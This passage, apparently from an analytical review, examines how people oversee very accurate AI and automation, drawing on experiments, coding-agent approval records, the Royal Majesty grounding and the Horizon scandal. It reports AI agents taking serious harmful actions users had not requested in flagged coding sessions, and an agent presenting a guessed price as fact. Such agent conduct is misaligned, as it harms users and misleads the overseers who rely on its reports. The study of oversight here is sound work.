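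The argument for including people needs evidence that they catch the most harmful errors in particular. If they catch dangerous and trivial errors at the same rate, including them may still be worthwhile, but only if the dangerous errors they catch would have done more harm than the mistakes they introduce by changing correct answers. Most of the pooled experiments measured performance in other ways, so they can't show which errors people caught.

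Another objection, raised by Xu and colleagues, is that a second AI used in place of a human reviewer might miss the same things as the first. In their data, people were better at noticing everyday signs of fraud and manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. But people and the model also shared blind spots. The model got about 31% of the questions wrong, and on roughly seven in ten of those, most people were wrong too.

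Responsibility is another reason to keep a person involved. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible for a decision, and that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses. This supports having someone who can stop the machine and explain what happened. It doesn't justify overruling answers that are probably right, since knowing who is responsible does little to help a patient harmed by a needless override.

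Deference may also weaken the skills people need to notice when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a machine erodes the abilities that oversight requires, and leaves people least prepared for rare events. Short experiments don't measure this loss, so they may make deference look better than it would be over ten years. But people can practise without their answers replacing the machine's. The tree provides some of this practice, since the first person judges every case unaided.

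### How one reviewer can make both mistakes

The reviewer in the example overturned 95 right answers and left 20 wrong ones uncorrected, so she relied on the machine too little in some cases and too much in others. If five of the machine's 50 errors were dangerous but looked like ordinary right answers, she could make all 125 overrides without correcting any of those five, and someone who counted her overrides would still think she was vigilant.

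In the face-matching experiments, people both followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Hua and colleagues made the simulated system err on the pairs that a real algorithm had found hardest to classify. When the system was wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so its advice had led some of them to abandon a correct answer. The same group also rejected enough of the system's correct answers that their overall accuracy was lower than the system's.

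Telling such a reviewer to trust the machine more would lead her to reject less of its correct advice but accept more of its wrong advice. If she halved both her correct and her mistaken overrides, accuracy would rise from 88.5% to about 91.8%, but the number of machine errors she left uncorrected would rise from 20 to 35. Telling her to trust it less would do the reverse. Berger and colleagues distinguish a person's general willingness to accept advice from her ability to tell good advice from bad, and only improving that ability can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

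Some people have enough of this ability to make no mistakes of either kind, at least for a short time. In the second experiment by Carragher and colleagues, a few participants reached 100% accuracy with a system that was right 95% of the time, so they corrected all of its errors and overturned none of its right answers. Some of these participants may have been lucky, because the system made few errors.

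## Field records, surveys and official inquiries

Professionals at work have deadlines, customers and long-standing habits that participants in a one-hour experiment lack. Researchers have studied them by hiring people to do their usual jobs, analysing companies' records and running surveys. Official investigators have reconstructed what went wrong after disasters. This evidence is closer to everyday use, but much of it lacks a fair comparison group or a record of which answers were right.

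### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, studied whether professionals relax when their AI improves. He began with a model of a recruiter who decides whether to interview a candidate. An AI gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. If half of all candidates are good enough, the odds that this one is good enough are

(s/(1 − s))^(a − 1)

where a is the AI's precision. The score is worthless when a is 1 and becomes more informative as a rises. The recruiter can follow the score or study the application. Studying always reveals the right answer but costs her C, measured as a share of what a right decision is worth. She therefore studies an application only if the score leaves the candidate's chance of being good enough between C and 1 − C.

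Let C be 0.1. An AI that is right 75% of the time by itself has a precision of 2. With its help, the recruiter studies 80% of applications and decides 99.0% of them correctly. An AI that is right 85% of the time has a precision of about 2.7. With this one, she studies only 49% of applications, and her accuracy falls to 98.4%. She is still better off, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the lost accuracy. As the AI approaches perfection, her accuracy rises back towards 100%.

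To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their normal rates, about $40 an hour on average, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each screened 44 applications for a job that required mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each candidate had done in a mathematics test. He randomly gave each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or one that reported the correct answer. The instructions told them roughly how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, using the AI for the last eight, and then judged 32 more without feedback. The table covers those 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

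| AI | Share of AI's advice followed | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua's study is well known for finding that recruiters did better with the worse AI. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, on a scale from 1 to 10. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that scale, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

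The difference in time is much clearer, but "falling asleep" describes it poorly. Recruiters with the two better AIs spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the weakest AI spent 50% longer. This last group did not open many more sections of each application, so they may have spent the extra time deciding whether to believe the AI. The paper also reports that they learned to work with it better, but their advantage over recruiters without AI was about three points in both halves of the task.

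The results most relevant to flawless advisors come from the recruiters who used the perfect AI. They were told it was more than 99% accurate, and the feedback during practice never contradicted this. They still overruled about 15% of its recommendations and were wrong every time. Recruiters who considered themselves experienced gained about 11 points from the perfect AI, while the others gained about 17. These professionals, who were paid for accuracy, showed the same underreliance as participants in the face-matching experiments.

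Collins argues that the recruiters with the 85% AI paid too much attention to the applications. If they had accepted every recommendation without reading any, their accuracy would have been about ten percentage points higher than it was, and about ten points higher than that of the group with the weaker AI. He would take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. His objection reveals the assumption the model depends on most, that a recruiter who studies an application always judges it correctly. Recruiters who studied applications without AI were right 72% of the time, so many of the corrections made by recruiters with AI were bound to be mistakes.

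Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the differences between the groups. The instructions described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to these words more than to the numbers, and a company could change the words without making its AI worse. He expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the difference in time but not the difference in accuracy.

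Dell'Acqua would keep recruiters involved because they may have information an AI lacks, or notice when applicants have written their résumés to score well with the software. That may be true of real hiring, but his experiment gave recruiters little opportunity to show it, because they had to judge only mathematical ability, from a few facts about each candidate.

### What users of coding agents approve

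Companies that sell AI agents have records of millions of real sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code, who can approve actions one at a time or let the tool run without asking. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and those with about 750 sessions chose it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

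Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This would explain why interruptions did not become rarer, as they should have if people simply cared less over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* counters that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

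Interruptions would increase somewhat even if nobody became more watchful. Users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing one, but users who have turned on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. If people interrupted 1% of turns when approving actions by hand and 21% when not, regardless of experience, then a rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% would raise interruptions from 5% to 9%, as in the records. That gap is probably unrealistically large, so something else likely changed too, but the increases in automatic approval and interruptions are not independent evidence.

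The experienced users may also have been comfortable with automation from the start, since they were all heavy users. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and ends in early 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. Anthropic mentions two further explanations, that experienced users take on harder tasks and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action.

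Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to carry on alone.

In figures Anthropic published in August 2026, users' approvals look more like habit. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to cover any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. But users rejected 39% of the work plans Claude presented.

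An approval rate of 97% can't show by itself whether people read the prompts. If 3% of commands were unsafe and users refused exactly those, the rate would still be 97%, and their supervision would be perfect. Judging the users requires knowing which commands they should have refused, so the company's test with planted dangerous commands is more informative than the approval rate. In that test, 1,053 paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The 39% has a similar problem, since a user can reject a sensible plan just because she wants something else.

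Anthropic also had a model look for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. The model judged that a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which an automated check decided what to allow. Because all these sessions had been flagged, the percentages don't give the risk of an ordinary session under either system. Users also chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

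### Habit or selective supervision

People who supervise selectively should approve harmless actions without reading them closely but keep reading the dangerous ones, while people acting from habit will approve both. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and opening files that contain passwords or other secrets.

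People were somewhat more careful with sensitive actions. Without close review, 36% often let an agent connect to the internet or outside tools, and 21% often let it read secrets, which is still a high rate for an action that could expose a company's passwords. Overall, 64% often approved at least one of the seven kinds of action without close review.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code weren't much more careful about its actions: 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous kinds of action without close review. Reviewing actions matters because a command can delete data or leak a password and leave no trace in the finished code.

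Other results don't fit the idea that developers supervise agents more closely when the risk is higher. Developers who gave agents more freedom approved more actions without review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards that might have made up for it. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve without review (70%) than people who didn't (43%). This gap remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

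Differences between developers also accounted for 28% of the variation in how much freedom agents got, while average differences between activities such as testing and security accounted for only 2%. The rest is unexplained, though some of it may come from developers adjusting to risk in their own ways.

The answers about intervention suggest how both readings could be partly right. When asked why they stepped in, 65% of developers said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers thus seem to supervise selectively, watching for work that departs from what they wanted, but to approve individual steps largely from habit. This would also explain why users reject so many plans, which describe the direction of the work, and so few commands, which are small steps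 that usually look alike.

The survey relied on people's memories of what they did rather than on observation. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid research platform, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. A better test would use company records to follow the same users over time. If users supervise selectively, they should refuse fewer harmless commands as they gain experience but just as many dangerous ones.

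### Stated trust and daily use

Many programmers use AI tools that they say they distrust. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow runs a large annual survey of people who write code. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In 2025, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of these tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). If the 79% and 46% figures describe the same group, at least a quarter of developers were using tools whose accuracy they distrusted.

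The latest survey seems to record a reversal. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents have some trust in what AI produces, up from 31% a year earlier. But the two surveys offered different answers to choose from. These were the choices in 2026:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
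| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% figure includes every answer that begins with "I trust it". More than half of those answers come from people who trust the output when they can easily check it, and some of them would probably have called themselves distrustful a year earlier. The survey therefore can't show how much trust has risen. The 6.6% who would rely on AI for important decisions is a better indication of how many developers regard it as close to flawless.

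Use is far more common than that kind of trust. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. They can do this without trusting the tools that much if they check the results or use AI only where errors do little harm. Some do seem to limit their use in this way. Among those who develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers depend on.

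The sensible rule "when I can easily verify" may cover less of the work than people think. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. A developer may intend to check everything and still not have time.

These surveys are also a poor guide to developers as a whole. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels. People who have stopped visiting the site because an AI now answers their questions are less likely to see the survey. Programmers also often see AI make mistakes, and in 2025 two thirds complained of solutions that were almost right. We may therefore learn little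 from their caution about people whose AI advisor hardly ever makes a visible mistake.

### Colonoscopy after months with AI

Surveys and approval records show what people do while they have an AI. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of what happens when doctors in Poland who are used to AI must work without it. The doctors were performing colonoscopies, in which they use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

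Four Polish centres introduced such a program at the end of 2021. From then on, doctors had the AI for some examinations and not others, assigned at random by date. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the program's introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained when the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

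The researchers suggest that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive or less skilled without it. Newspapers reported the result as evidence that AI makes doctors worse at their jobs. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

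Examinations with AI in the second period suggest the same thing. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the doctors had done before they had any AI, although randomised trials have generally found that such programs raise detection. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up part of the loss. It is equally possible that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas or that shorter examinations missed more of them, and these figures cannot rule out either explanation. A stronger study would also follow centres that never introduced AI, because other influences, such as a busy winter, would affect them too.

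Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the program to mark something, and so searched the screen less actively when it was off. That habit might fade within days of working without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The study did not measure where doctors looked or how quickly their detection recovered, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

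The doctors had no AI to rely on when they missed the adenomas, so the fall is also not overreliance in the usual sense. But if doctors who use AI find fewer growths by themselves, they will notice fewer of the growths that the AI misses, and the AI's record will look closer to flawless than it is.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The best-documented case of people trusting a navigation system that had failed is the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the antenna cable of its satellite navigation receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores drift from wind and currents. The ship moved slowly off course for a day and a half. On the night of 10 June, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about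 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in 1997. When the receiver lost its signal, it beeped faintly for about a second and then showed "DR", for dead reckoning, in small type on its display. The autopilot did not detect the change and kept steering by the receiver's estimated positions. Its alarm for false positions compared the receiver's figures with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both were now calculated from the same speed and heading, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound.

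The officers plotted the ship's position every hour using the same receiver. A second navigation system, Loran-C, used radio signals from land and worked throughout the voyage. The NTSB concluded that regularly comparing the two would have revealed the error. Each comparison would have taken about a minute, and the officers had the equipment and were trained to read it, so this was overreliance even in the narrow sense.

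As the ship approached land, the officers also explained away signs that something was wrong. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one and took it for the buoy that marked the start of the route to Boston, which was actually some 15 miles away. The second officer didn't see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. By then the officers had a precise position on a screen, and they found it easier to fit each ambiguous sign to that position than to treat the sign as evidence that the position was wrong.

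The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated system among the causes, together with poor training by the cruise line, faults in the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. A less trusting crew might have caught the error, but a louder alarm, or an autopilot that could detect when the receiver had lost its signal, might also have helped the same crew catch it.

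Investigators can show how an error passed through every check on one voyage, but not how dangerous such trust is in general, because they seldom study the ships that arrive safely. Suppose that on 900 of 1,000 voyages nobody compares the two systems, and nine of those ships run aground, along with one of the other 100. Investigators would find that the crew had failed to compare the systems in 90% of the groundings, yet both groups would have had the same 1% risk. On the *Royal Majesty* the causal link is clear, since a comparison with Loran-C would have exposed the fault, but nobody knows how many other crews skipped the comparison and came to no harm.

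Investigators know in hindsight which buoy was the wrong one, so they pick out the signs that pointed to the error from the many others that officers correctly ignored. Accident reports also contain few cases of underreliance, because nobody opens an inquiry when a captain distrusts a correct position and wastes fuel and time on a longer route. If we judged only from inquiries, we would conclude that people nearly always trust machines too much, even if that were false.

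### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain's Post Office scandal, users noticed errors in an accounting system, but the Post Office, which owned it, refused to believe them. From 1999, the Post Office installed the system, called Horizon and built by Fujitsu, in its thousands of branches. Subpostmasters, who run most of these branches as independent businesses, entered their sales and counted their cash, and Horizon calculated how much cash there should be. If the cash fell short, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

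Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Scotland tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

In December 2019, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024. A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted on the basis of Horizon's figures, and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the affair.

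Williams also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. For all practical purposes, he wrote, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Horizon is therefore an awkward example of misplaced trust, because some officials may have sincerely believed in the system, while others had reason to doubt it and much to lose by saying so. The inquiry can use emails and testimony to establish what people knew, but it is harder to determine how much of the harm came from trust in a computer and how much from an institution protecting itself.

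Courts also relied on Horizon, though they had less reason to protect it. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it burdensome and of little use. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants could challenge this presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults, and subpostmasters often didn't know they existed. The Post Office told many of those who complained that nobody else was having the same problem.

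The presumption also rests on a mistake about probability. Suppose a system handles monthly accounts for 10,000 branches, or 120,000 sets of accounts a year, and creates a false shortfall in one set in 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time, but it still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters also cause 12, a shortfall is as likely to come from the software as from theft. A court sees only the shortfalls, not the 119,976 sets of accounts that balanced, so the system's excellent overall record is of very little help in deciding who was at fault.

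The same reasoning applies to any very accurate system whose outputs people investigate only when they look bad, such as a program that flags fraudulent benefit claims. The court needs to know how many shortfalls are false compared with how many are real, and it can't find out if everyone who reports a false shortfall is treated as a suspect. Each conviction would also have seemed to confirm that Horizon was right, since a shortfall caused by a bug was then officially recorded as theft. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the law should keep presuming that computers work.

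## Tests of ways to keep reviewers alert

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a second navigation system and knew how to use it, but nothing on an ordinary voyage prompted them to compare the two. Researchers have tried many ways to prompt such checks, including planted errors, bonuses and redesigned screens. Evaluating any of these methods requires measuring both the share of wrong advice that reviewers catch and the share of right advice that they reject, because a method that only makes people more suspicious raises both.

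Suppose an AI gets 10 of 1,000 answers wrong. A measure to keep reviewers alert raises the share of errors they catch from 50% to 80%, but also raises the share of right answers they reject from 1% to 3%. Reviewers then catch 3 more errors and reject about 20 more right answers. The measure is worthwhile only if an uncaught error is more than 6.6 times as bad as a needless rejection. This is likely when screening for bombs or tumours, but not in most office work.

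### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports use a technique called threat image projection, in which a computer inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the image again with the threat removed. If not, staff search the bag. If she clears a bag with a fictional threat in it, a message tells her that she missed one. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues.

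The technique is meant to make threats appear more often, give screeners feedback and measure each screener's performance. The evidence is strongest for measurement. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the real items. A screener whose detection rate for fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

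Screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so their scores overstate how many real threats they would catch. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners said that about a third of the fictional threats looked unrealistic. About 100 fictional threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but a score reliable enough for career decisions would take nearly 500. The average screener saw 345 in six months.

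It is less clear that planting fictional threats improves detection. Every screener in the study received them, so there was no comparison group, and the system kept no usable record of false alarms. In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to test the question at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila (Cormier and Fobes, 1996, *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*). *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* infers a benefit from research linking feedback to motivation and performance, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. Screeners who only ever encounter fictional threats may also start to assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional threat.

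### Planted targets in the laboratory

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran laboratory experiments on seven ways to help people find rare targets, including searching in pairs and slowing people down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only method that improved detection was adding bursts of images in which targets were common and people received feedback.

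In that experiment, people searched 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. They no longer missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms and became no better at telling targets from harmless objects. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that later studies of cytologists and airport screeners found that this ability did improve. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to repeat it often.

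The planted targets also need to resemble the real ones. Wolfe's participants found a rare tool more easily when another tool appeared often, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. By analogy, planting spelling mistakes in an AI's reports may do little to help a reviewer notice an invented quotation.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Their laboratory version gave each image to only one reader and used the time saved for extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. They told participants about the extra images because they could not deceive radiologists in real clinics.

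Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading, in which two people check each image. In the first experiment, people searched for a letter T. With planted targets, they took 23 seconds on average to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Hits and false alarms both appeared to rise with planted targets, and a second experiment with tumour-like shapes gave the same pattern. Neither experiment showed a convincing improvement in telling targets from other images, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. But many people who review AI already work alone, and a comparison with double reading can't show how much planted targets would help them.

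Planted errors may help partly because they change what reviewers learn from feedback. If a reviewer is told the right answer to every ordinary case, most of the feedback confirms that nothing was wrong, and she learns that errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback on each answer. *When experience does not promote expertise* found a similar problem in a task of spotting fake IDs. Feedback can therefore help people judge how good an advisor is and still make them less likely to report its rare errors.

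### Labelling rare blood cells

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 people who competed for small prizes on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. They judged whether each white blood cell was a blast, the cancerous kind in this task. Participants got feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. They got no feedback on the rest, which were the cases of interest, and 20% of those showed blasts.

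The researchers varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the feedback images. With 20%, people missed 35% to 40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the normal cells. With 50%, they missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. Normal cells were four times as common as blasts, so a one-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate added four times as many mistakes as a one-point drop in the miss rate removed.

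The balanced feedback images also raised the share of blasts from 20% to 30% of all the images people saw. People may therefore have reported more blasts partly because they saw more of them and partly because of what they learned from the feedback.

Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, so Epping and colleagues could correct their answers afterwards. The researchers used the images with known answers to estimate how far off each person's probabilities were. Their formula had the same form as Li and Steyvers' model of how people translate an AI's confidence scores. They then averaged nine people's corrected answers and corrected the average in the same way. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, this procedure missed about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of normal cells. Groups of nine who voted yes or no missed 28% of blasts.

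The second correction was essential. With only the first, individuals missed around 60% of blasts, because many of their corrected probabilities for real blasts fell below 50%. The procedure improves the final labels without making anyone more alert. It also needs enough cases with known answers, which are hard to collect when errors are very rare.

### Thinking first and practising on failures

Other measures try to make people form their own view before they accept an AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs in 2021, with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Depending on the design, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to request it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave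 the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Thinking first can also make people reject good advice. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's reading agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Forced delays don't always help either, since slower searching in Wolfe's experiments did not reduce misses when the search was difficult.

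Training can instead show people failures. In the 2008 process-control experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some of the 24 participants saw the system make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the information behind each diagnosis. This did not guarantee that they would catch a wrong one, and the groups of about 12 were too small to show much about how often they did. The experiment also tested people soon after training, while a reviewer of a very reliable AI might wait months for the next failure.

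### Paying people to work it out themselves

Ordinary pay for accuracy can encourage overreliance. *When Thinking Pays Off* explains why with a model of someone who can accept an AI's answer or work out her own. If a is the AI's chance of being right, h her own chance, c the cost of her effort and L the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer, she should accept the AI's answer whenever

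a ≥ h − c/L

If a reviewer earns 6 pence more for a right answer than for a wrong one, and would give up 0.6 pence to avoid the effort of working it out, she is better off accepting the AI's answer even when the AI is up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than she is. A bonus for answers she works out herself can cancel this incentive.

The paper tested two such bonuses with 180 people, 60 in each group. They had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying average accuracy by the average number of photographs finished.

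| Pay for a correct answer | AI's answer accepted outright | Accuracy | Images finished | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it alone | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 | 17.0 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright, but accuracy barely changed. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, although the targeted bonus raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, an ordinary t-test on a gap that small would give a t of about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance. The paper reports a t of 5.0, probably because of its weighting, which seems to count each person many times.

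The targeted bonus looked most useful on images that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, though by the same ordinary test this could also be due to chance. On images where the AI was better, people accepted its answer outright 52% of the time instead of 73%, yet they became no less accurate. Some had chosen to "solve" the image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. With the untargeted bonus, people chose to solve the image and gave the same answer as the AI 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. An employer who counted how often people chose to solve the image would therefore overestimate how much the bonus increased independent thought.

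Rewards can also direct attention to rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when targets earned unequal rewards, although a target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward.

### Warnings and explanations

Telling people about an AI's weaknesses seems to do little by itself. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, participants received one of five introductions to the program. Some saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the program's prediction a lot.

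Only this last introduction reliably changed people's ratings of individual predictions compared with an introduction without examples, and it had no clear effect on their general trust in the program. The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how closely people's trust matched the program's performance, while the set of images they saw explained about 31%. Because the experiment recorded only ratings, it can't show whether the warning would have helped people catch wrong diagnoses.

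Explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with experiments where people and a simulated AI looked for the exit of a maze. In hard mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance, because following a route is much easier than finding one. In easy mazes, it made little difference because people could already check the answer easily.

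Making answers easier to check matters most when the advisor is very accurate. In the earlier example, a $2 check was worth making only if the error rate was above 0.4%. If a direct link to the relevant sentence cuts the cost to 20 cents, the check is worth making at any error rate above 0.04%. An explanation that only makes the answer sound sensible doesn't reduce the work of checking, and it may persuade people to skip the check.

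### Displays for overseeing AI agents

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make the work of AI agents easier to check. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web and records each step in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it, and only three of those participants noticed. Many participants found the agent's record of its steps too long and repetitive to read.

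The second study compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Linked text | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% |

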